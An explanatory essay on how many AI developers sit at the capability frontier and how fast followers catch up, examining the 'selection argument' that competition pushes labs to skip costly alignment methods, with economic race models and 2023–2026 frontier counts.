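# How many developers are at the AI frontier, and how fast their capabilities spread

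## The selection argument and the number of developers it assumes

AI alignment is the field that tries to build artificial intelligence systems that do, or at least try to do, what people want of them. Its methods often require more computing power or more months of work, or make a model perform a little worse. A small group of companies at the AI frontier builds the most capable models, and other organisations reach the same level later. A developer that accepts the drawbacks of alignment methods therefore competes with rivals that do not. Whether this competition is strong enough to drive out cautious developers depends on how many rivals there are and how closely they follow.

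One argument in AI safety holds that if an alignment method makes AI slower, weaker or more expensive, some developer will leave it out. That developer's systems will do better, and the careful developer will lose customers and influence until its care has little effect. On this view, a method counts as a solution only if it has little or no disadvantage of this kind. This can be called the selection argument, because competition selects which developers keep their influence. It works only if many independent developers can build comparably capable systems, which is the many-developers premise.

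### Where the argument comes from

The best-known statements of the argument come from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI when he made them. Several appear in one online discussion. Rose (2019), in *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, asked how OpenAI's safety work could help when competitors were free to ignore it, just as founding a company to make safer cars achieves nothing if few people buy them. A commenter replied with a passage from Christiano, which argues that nobody can use uncompetitive alignment techniques unless others do too, because whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will by default build the most efficient systems. Likewise, a less prudent country could overtake one that holds its own industry back.

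Christiano then joined the discussion and took a milder position than the short version of the argument. There are "only so many developers", he wrote, and if the moral case is clear enough and the sacrifice small enough, the leaders might all accept it. If the leaders are willing to invest in safety, one could imagine them "surviving a degree of non-competitiveness in line with the size of their lead", though he added that the real situation is messier. In the passage the commenter had quoted, he also expected society to accept some loss of efficiency for the sake of alignment, with coordination getting harder as the loss grows. So Christiano never held that alignment methods must lose no efficiency to count. That conclusion follows from his reasoning only where the leaders have no lead and cannot coordinate.

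Alignment researchers call what developers give up to align a system an alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, by the pseudonymous markovial, counts money, developer time, computing power and lost performance. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum, where aligning a system destroys all its usefulness. Most researchers expect something in between, and Christiano sees two options in that case. Companies and governments can pay the tax, by accepting the extra burden and holding a system back until it is aligned, or researchers can reduce it, by finding aligned methods that work nearly as well as unaligned ones. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, the transcript of a talk at the 2019 EA Global conference, went through approaches to reducing the tax. A newsletter summary below *AI alignment landscape*, his post of the slides,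 classes part of AI policy as work that improves the ability to pay it.

How much technical work has to accomplish therefore depends on how much competitive disadvantage the leading developers can accept. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit more pessimistic about the problem, worried less about this. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in 2019, Christiano called competitiveness "a key desideratum" and described MIRI as more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing, such as copying a strawberry without doing much damage in the process. Such a limited system helps only if its builders have time to use it before someone else builds a general one, so the disagreement is partly about how long a lead lasts.

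### Competing on performance, cost and date

A system can be competitive in three ways, and the number of developers matters differently for each. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) called a system performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive to the extent that it is cheaper to build or run, and date-competitive to the extent that it can be ready before its rivals or soon after them.

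He illustrated the difference with imagined futures. In one, AI systems at some level start improving so fast that whoever controls the first one gains a decisive advantage. The outcome then depends almost entirely on who finishes first, and a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it needs 100 more days. In another, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, with no single party in charge. Cost and performance decide which designs spread, and a head start of a few months hardly matters. In a third, powerful factions are in a decade-long cold conflict. The most capable AI advisers would win, and low cost would matter much less.

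A sprint involves only the developers who are close to the lead when it starts, so the present size of the leading group matters a lot, though a single rival close behind is enough to make delay dangerous. In a race lasting decades, everyone who can eventually catch up takes part. Kokotajlo expected many designs to appear in that case, with small differences in cost and performance outweighing luck. Having few developers at the frontier is therefore reassuring mainly if the dangerous period is short.

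Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the tax along similar lines in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of capability, which can be expressed as the extra computing needed to regain it. If a model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned version, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike roughly guessed this tax at 5–20% of the cost of developing its base model, GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay caused by alignment work, which took about nine months for GPT-3. Reusing data and code later cut that to about three.

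Those delays are similar in length to the leads that developers now hold. A leader four months ahead could take a three-month delay and stay in front, but a nine-month delay would put it behind. The figures are old, and Leike warned that more capable models will at some point need different techniques, so even if the old process has become faster, that is little evidence of how long the next one will take.

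### The four premises

Written out, the selection argument has four premises:

1. Several actors can build comparable systems.
2. At least one of them will skip a costly safety method.
3. Those who skip it gain ground on those who use it.
4. No agreement or rule stops them.

Whether a rival counts as "comparable" in the first premise depends on the size of the tax. A rival whose best system is 5% worse than the leader's is a threat if the tax makes the leader's system 10% worse, but not if it makes it 2% worse. The same holds for time. Christiano's remark about leads implies that a group of developers willing to accept the tax can delay by a total of up to its lead over the fastest developer that refuses. The gap between first and second place is irrelevant if both are willing. Whether the delay recurs also matters. With a six-month lead, a delay of two months for each new generation of models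 uses up the lead in three generations, if the rival accepts no delay and otherwise keeps pace.

The second premise depends on the number of developers. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of skipping the method, the chance that at least one skips it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 10%, this is 27% for three developers, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. With *p* at 50%, it is 88% for just three developers, so having few developers helps a lot only when each is fairly likely to use the method. Assuming independence is also crude, because developers watch each other. If one skips the method, the others have a reason to skip it too, and a shared scare could make all of them more cautious. In the interview with AI Impacts, Christiano expected more restraint as the evidence of danger became clearer, because people do not want to build AI that destroys what they value.

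Agreements also get harder to reach as the number of developers grows. Three developers form three pairs that must trust or check each other, and ten form 45. Nationality can matter as much as the number of developers, since two in rival states may find a deal harder to reach than five under one government. According to *Alignment is not all you need*, national regulation falls short because companies in several countries build frontier models, while global coordination is slow and defectors stand to gain a lot.

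Whether skipping a method brings any advantage depends on the size and sign of the tax, not on the number of developers. Leike's essay contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with more conservative safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted, although Leike pointed out that the products also differed in other ways. In contrast, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, because the aligned model had been trained to be helpful. The tax was negative in that case, so a market with fifty developers would have pushed all of them towards the aligned version. Kokotajlo also thought it plausible that developers gain little by cutting corners, in which case restraint would put them at a disadvantage only if competition were extremely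 intense.

Even a monopolist could skip a safety method for commercial reasons. Leike wrote that, without any competitor, a weaker model is still worth less to customers and each day of delay still costs sales. Having few developers reduces selection, but it doesn't determine how each of them will behave.

It is also unclear how large a tax would make a developer lose out to competitors. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch. Rose, restating Christiano's view, said social measures could probably handle a gap below 10%. Both are guesses, and they need not conflict, since a rule that binds every seller removes the customer's reason to switch. Leike made an exception for AI that does alignment research inside a company, because it does not compete for customers. If its work would otherwise cost 1% of a new model's development budget,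 a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

### Who leads, and how soon others arrive

The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. It is often measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023, as measured by the ECI, has come from the United States. The public frontier covers only models that outsiders can use, so the frontier is higher than the public frontier if a company keeps the strongest model for its own staff.

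A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at or near the frontier, and every count of such developers needs a stated cutoff. A company whose best model matches the frontier of five months ago counts with a six-month cutoff and drops out with a three-month one. A fast follower reaches a capability within months of the first developer to do so. The usual example, according to *Model capabilities and four minute mile*, is the run of reasoning models that several companies released soon after OpenAI's o1. (A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers.)

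Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, as GPT-4 was, or not at all. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, it is six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data, so training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

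Differences in compute are one reason to doubt that all followers are alike. The four-minute-mile essay attributes the clustering of top models partly to roughly similar access to capital and computing. The leaders may have similar access, but many of the developers behind them do not. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

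"Lag" can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. Epoch AI measured this lag when it put the best open-weight models four months behind the closed frontier on average since January 2026. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. If the follower is *G* points behind, the frontier has been rising by *v* points a year, and the follower will rise by *w* points a year, then the backward-looking lag is *G*/*v* years and the forward-looking lag is *G*/*w* years. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the frontier did.

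The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ by months at measured rates of progress. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. A follower 7 points behind the frontier has a backward-looking lag of six months. If it improves at 14 points a year, it will take another six months to reach today's frontier. At 6 points a year it will take 14 months, and by then a leader that kept its pace would be about 16 points above today's frontier. The selection argument depends on the forward-looking lag, because that is the time a cautious leader has. Estimating it requires a forecast, whereas the backward-looking lag can be calculated from past scores.

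How many developers lead now is a separate question from how fast others catch up. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and that the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks. One model was on top at any moment in both periods, but GPT-4's developer had far more time to spend on caution. The frequent changes do not prove that the field is large, because three companies that keep overtaking each other would produce the same record.

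In the 2019 discussion that Rose began, one commenter suggested that only three to six organisations might have a serious chance of building artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. With so few developers, an agreement could be feasible for a while, though how long it lasted would depend on the developers outside it.

### What would count as evidence

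The many-developers premise would gain support if the best models from several separately controlled organisations stayed close in capability over many releases, on tests the organisations could not prepare for. A newcomer reaching the frontier, or a follower keeping up without copying the leaders' outputs, would be stronger evidence than another release from an established leader. A follower that relies on those outputs slows down when the leaders do.

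The premise would be weaker if the leading group stayed at two or three developers while the forward-looking lag of everyone else grew. Signs that the leaders hold much stronger models than they release would also count against it, because the public gap would then understate their lead. A mixed result is also possible, with few leaders and a dozen other developers six months behind. The leaders could then delay by a few months without losing the lead if all of them accepted the delay, but a method that slowed them by a year would still let another developer overtake them.

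## What economic models say about few and many competitors

Some of the mathematical models of AI races built by economists and AI researchers let the number of competitors vary. These give a rough idea of how many rivals the selection argument requires. In most of them, two rivals are enough to make a race dangerous, and adding more usually makes it worse. How much worse depends on what the rivals know about each other and how much the winner gains. However, a small group can agree on restraint more easily than a large one.

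### A race between teams that choose how safe to be

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

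The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.5, a team with no skill that takes no precautions beats the most skilled team if that team takes every precaution. If µ is 5, dropping every precaution makes up for only a fifth of the largest possible difference in skill.

Teams also differ from a single cautious builder in that they may care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own safety level, under three assumptions about information.

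- **No information.** Teams do not know even their own capability, so all choose the same safety level *s*. Cutting it by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if µ is at least *en*. More teams means less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.
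- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take risks, and strong teams take fewer or none.
- **Public information.** Everyone knows every team's capability. The best team wins, with a safety level equal to its lead over the second-best team divided by *e*, again up to 1. To beat it, the second team would have to take so much risk that it may as well let the leader win.

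At an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Adding teams increases the danger in almost every case. It reduces the danger only under private information when skill matters a lot. Under private information only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At this enmity, the risks with two and five teams are equal at a µ of about 3.8, and above that five teams are safer. Where the two risks are equal, they are only about 5%, so extra teams help only where the race was already fairly safe.

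Under public information, where teams know each other's capabilities, the number of teams affects safety only by changing the size of the leader's lead. With more teams, the best two are usually closer together: the average gap is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. But a leader with a given lead chooses the same safety level whether one team or thirty are behind it. If developers know roughly where they stand, the measured lead is therefore more informative than the number of developers. A developer with little chance of ever being second adds almost nothing to the danger.

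Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) later used a different model and found that revealing capabilities reduces risk, except when rivalry is fierce and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

### What happens when another lab joins

A more recent paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models the race in calendar time, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that goes faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all the labs.

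| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least *n* times the monthly discount rate, plus κ(*n* − 1)π. Here *n* is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The required reduction grows with *n* because each lab counts only its own share of the harm its speed could do, and because there are more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's calibration, it is 0.25% a month for one lab, the same as under a common rule, 5.0% for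 two, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Going from one lab to two therefore raises the probability of catastrophe from 6% to 53%, far more than all the later steps together.

These percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set κ so that three labs would race at that speed. The model is not evidence that three labs are dangerous, because it assumes they are. It estimates how the danger would change with two or four labs, and that estimate depends heavily on the value of being first. Halving κ with three labs lowers the risk to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing one lab.

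Another assumption is that the total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many labs share it. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, competitive pressure is greatest with three labs, and labs can slow down as more join. The total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion in a model where the industry has a fixed amount of resources. Dividing these among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each firm expects reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do that firm more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in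 the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources reduces the risk of catastrophe if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but increases it if there are more.

Having many capable developers does not always mean a fierce race. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so some of the race would remain. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that competing firms deploy too early when being first brings large advantages, but may also wait too long so that they can learn from their rivals' experience.

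### Computing prices and the safety tax

The models so far treat rivals as equals, apart from luck. Jensen and colleagues examined the case where one has an advantage. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The parameter θ measures the safety tax, their term for the alignment tax. If performance rises by 1%, safety falls by θ% unless the developer spends more on safety. Two other parameters, α and β, measure how well safety and performance respond to extra computing power.

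With two identical developers, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if the tax, θ, is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%. If θ is 0.5, they rise by 19%. So cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely when the tax is high and less likely when it is low. Making chips scarce could backfire if safety needs a lot of computing.

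A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the developer spends some of it on racing harder. Jensen and colleagues found the same pattern with attitudes to safety. Subsidising the developer that considers safety harder to achieve usually helps if its view differs greatly from its rival's, but often makes things worse if the difference is modest. A slight advantage for one developer therefore does not necessarily make the field safer. The advantage has to be large enough that the developer can stop worrying about the others.

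### When two rivals are enough

In a standard economic model called Bertrand competition, two sellers compete as hard as twenty. Suppose two developers sell the same AI service at a cost of $1.00 per task, and one adopts a safety method that raises its cost to $1.10. The other can charge $1.09 and take every customer. If both have the same cost, each undercuts the other until the price equals the cost, which leaves neither with any profit to spend on safety and means a third seller couldn't push the price any lower.

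The example depends on customers caring only about price and on either seller being able to serve them all. If the cheaper developer has too few chips to serve everyone, the careful one keeps some customers and can charge more. Differences in quality or trust have a similar effect. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce (Cournot competition), the price falls gradually towards cost as more firms join, so the number of competitors matters again.

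A company with no competitors may still have to charge a competitive price if others could easily enter its market. The economist William Baumol's 1982 theory of contestable markets describes a market that outsiders can enter and leave without cost, using the same technology as the incumbent. If the incumbent raised its price above the competitive level, an outsider would enter, undercut it and leave with the profit. Counting only current AI developers could therefore understate the competitive pressure on them.

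But frontier AI fits the theory badly. An entrant cannot recover what it spent on training a model, and it may not have the leader's methods. If entry takes a year, the leader can bear an alignment tax for up to a year before it loses customers. The threat of entry also constrains a leader only if the entrant could reach a comparable level of capability. Contestability therefore extends the many-developers premise to potential developers, but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

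### When a few rivals can hold back

Having few developers matters more when safety depends on every one of them showing restraint. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of skipping a safety method, the chance that at least one skips it is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty. To keep that chance below half, each developer's own chance of skipping must be below about 21% with three developers and about 3% with twenty.

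Developers also react to each other, which can make restraint profitable. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains when firms can keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Suppose *n* equal firms with the same costs compete repeatedly. While they all keep prices high, each earns 1/*n* of the total profit in every period. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and after that a price war leaves every firm with nothing. The discount factor δ is the value today of one euro in the next period. Keeping prices high is worth 1/(*n*(1 − δ)) of one period's total profit to each firm and undercutting is worth 1, so high prices last only if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. That threshold is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.95 for twenty.

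The same logic applies to a costly safety method if a developer that skips it wins the whole market for one period, after which the others skip it too. At an interest rate of 10% per period, δ is 0.91, which is high enough to sustain cooperation among up to eleven firms. But an AI race may end early. If there is also a 30% chance in each period that someone gains an irreversible lead, δ falls to 0.64. Two developers could then still cooperate, but three could not. Having few rivals therefore helps less when a developer expects the next few years to be more decisive.

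Ivaldi and colleagues also find that restraint is harder to sustain when newcomers can enter briefly, when firms compete rarely, and when firms cannot see what the others charge. If a newcomer enters for one period with probability *q* and forces the price down to cost, two established firms need a discount factor of at least 1/(2 − *q*). With *q* at 50% this is 0.67, the same as with a permanent third rival. If two firms compete only every fourth period, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.84. Observing rivals is harder still when the restraint concerns a safety method that developers use inside their laboratories rather than a price.

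Experiments support the idea that firms collude more easily in very small groups. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reports on Cournot markets with two to five firms. There was some collusion with two firms, roughly the non-cooperative result with three, and no collusion with four or five. In a much longer experiment by Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, with 1,200 periods, two-firm markets gradually became collusive, but no four-firm market did so permanently. A shared danger, which was absent from these experiments, would give each firm a further reason to hold back.

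Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled that reason directly. Two profit-seeking firms develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and both can advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader facing a rival that always races still prefers to race, though slowing down would leave it only about 1.5% worse off.

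Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm's new AI systems stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build a lead before the other firm notices. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint is then possible only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the typical assumption of two players, but notes that the real race may have more. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) partly addresses the case of more than two, using a model in which stopping is final and every firm sees at once when another stops. Past a certain level of danger, the last firm still developing would rather stop than continue alone. The second-to-last firm knows this and can safely stop too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. The argument works for any number of firms, but each must be sure that the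 others are rational. Even with two firms, if each is slow to detect that the other has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops. If trust is also low, this is the only kind of equilibrium.

When there are more developers, one that slows down may also be less likely to get the others to follow. In Gan's model, if one of two labs slows down slightly, the other always slows down too. With three or four labs, the rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what a surviving lab is worth without it, and otherwise they speed up. The prize must be more than three times that value with three labs, and more than eight times with four.

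### How long a lead lasts when the leader slows down

A leader can also slow down without anyone's cooperation, for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose it is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *r* of full speed, while the follower continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month, so it lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months. A leader that is six months ahead and slows to half speed stays ahead for 12 months.

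The lead lasts longer if the follower depends on the leader, for example by copying its methods or training on its models' outputs. If *d* is the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader, and this part slows as much as the leader does, the follower's speed is 1 − *d* + *dr* and the lead lasts *L*/((1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)) months. With *d* at 0.5, a lead that would have lasted 12 months lasts 24.

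Slowing down instead of stopping does not increase the total delay a leader can absorb before the follower catches up. A leader that works at half speed for 12 months ends up six months behind its original schedule, as does one that stops completely for six months. If the follower is independent, either delay uses up a six-month lead. If a share *d* of the follower's progress is borrowed from the leader, a lead of *L* months allows a delay of *L*/(1 − *d*) months, which is 12 months when half is borrowed. The leader could then use a safety method that takes nine months without losing its lead, but it could not if the follower were independent.

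Both formulas assume that the follower can match the leader's full speed. If it can manage only 80% of that speed on its own, a leader six months ahead can run at half speed for 20 months, instead of 12, before the follower catches up. The formulas also treat every month of progress as equal, which may be wrong when AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's model, three racing labs take about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three to cover the second. A follower six months behind would be less than halfway up the scale when the leader finished.

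A leader that has room to slow down may still choose not to. In the restrained equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader gives up its whole lead by pausing, or by advancing only as fast as safety does, while the follower races to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh found that this is worthwhile for the leader only because the follower also holds back once it has caught up.

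## Counts of frontier developers from 2023 to 2026

In most of these economic models, the danger depends on how many developers are close to the leader, so a count needs a definition of "close". By 1 September 2026, two developers had released models at least as capable as the best model from three months earlier. Five had matched the best model from six months earlier, and ten had matched the best from a year earlier. Counts based on computing power, legal definitions or who has held first place give different numbers.

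### Models above a compute threshold

Regulators often use training compute thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models need extra rules. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about twice the lower threshold and a fifth of the higher one.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It projects about 10 such models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI estimated the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of the run, then assumed that the compute used for other models would be distributed below that maximum roughly as in the past. The 2030 projection is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if AI is very profitable and many companies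 take part.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) divides the total compute available for AI among models of different sizes. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, both with 90% confidence.

Much of this growth occurs because the thresholds are fixed. In Epoch AI's main scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, so today's largest run will have a tenth of the compute of the largest one 18 months from now. A developer can therefore cross a fixed threshold while falling further behind. The number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows much more slowly. Epoch AI put the historical median at three a year and projects 11 for 2030. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is higher, 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, but they assumed that more developers would train at the largest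 scale. Of the newcomers they gave as examples (xAI, Inflection and Mistral), only xAI was within 10 points of the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September 2026.

The forecasts are hard to check against actual counts. Kumar and Manning put the number of public models in April 2025 at about 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. A table that Epoch AI compiled in May 2026 has estimates above 10²⁶ for at least three models, including Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That is well short of the projected ten, but the table has no compute estimates for most recent closed models, including Google's Gemini series, so outsiders cannot tell whether the projection came true.

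Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, below both thresholds. It scored 148 on the ECI, while GPT-4.5, a year older, scored 138 with about 65 times the compute.

A count of models also overstates the number of competitors. In the scores Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, 22 models were within 8 points of the best, but 15 of them came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other seven came from six other developers. The selection argument is about organisations that decide separately whether to use a safety method, so the remaining counts here are of organisations.

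### Legal definitions

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the estimates of Epoch AI and of Kumar and Manning, at least seven developers have trained such a model: Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The threshold is a poor guide to which developers are at the frontier. Mistral passed it in 2024 and has since fallen far behind, while Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's much stronger V4 Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold.

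The number with actual obligations may differ. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act doesn't cover models available only outside the EU, and may not cover those placed on the market before August 2025. But it could apply to companies that modify someone else's model. The European Commission's August 2025 list of the first signatories to its voluntary code of practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list.

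California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier AI, uses a narrower definition. It counts a company as a "large frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, appear to qualify based on Epoch AI's compute estimates. Anthropic, Google and Meta meet the revenue condition and probably the compute condition, which would bring the total to five. The revenue condition could exclude a young company with a very capable model.

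### Distance from the best score

The ECI allows a more direct count. The table shows each developer's best score in Epoch AI's data from May and September 2026, with its distance from the top score in brackets.

| Developer | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 (0) | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 (0.8) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.6 (2.7) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 157.1 (5.4) |
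| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, 156.2 (3.2) | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 (0) |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 155.1 (4.2) | Muse Spark 1.2, 155.2 (7.3) |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, 154.3 (5.1) | Grok 4.6, 156.2 (6.3) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 (7.8) | Kimi K3, 157.3 (5.2) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max, 150.2 (9.2) | Qwen 3.8 Max, 156.4 (6.1) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | GLM-5.1, 149.9 (9.4) | GLM-5.2, 152.0 (10.5) |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, 146.5 (12.9) | V4 Pro, August version, 155.2 (7.3) |

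In May, three developers count as frontier with a cutoff of 4 points, and eight with a cutoff of 10. xAI misses the 5-point cutoff by less than a tenth of a point. DeepSeek had released V4 Pro in April, but it had no score yet because Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks.

The scores are uncertain enough to make such precise cutoffs doubtful. In May, all eight developers within 10 points had error ranges that overlapped GPT-5.5 Pro's. Epoch AI also estimates all scores together, so new test results can change the scores of old models. By September, GPT-5.5 Pro had gained 2.4 points and the original Muse Spark had lost 2.6. The middle column below shows how these changes affect the May count.

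| Cutoff | May models, May scores | May models, September scores | September models, September scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 points | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 points | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 points | 8 | 5 | 8 |

With a 5-point cutoff, the number of frontier developers in May falls from four to one, and the September count may change in the same way. Epoch AI also warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, benchmark scores understate how far some Chinese developers are from the top.

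The newest scores show a clear gap between the top two developers and the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic are within a point of each other, and the next six developers are 5.2 to 7.3 points behind. Of those six, only Moonshot and Google have error ranges that overlap with Claude Fable 5's. Five of the eight developers within 8 points are American and three are Chinese, so an agreement among them would have to include both countries.

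Another index suggests that the field opened up in the summer of 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) that the number of developers with a model above 50 on its Intelligence Index rose from two to six in about six weeks. The four newcomers were Z.ai, xAI, Meta and Moonshot. But a fixed score has the same weakness as a fixed compute threshold. Anthropic already had 60 points, while Meta and Z.ai had only 51. Three developers were within 4 points of the top: Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot.

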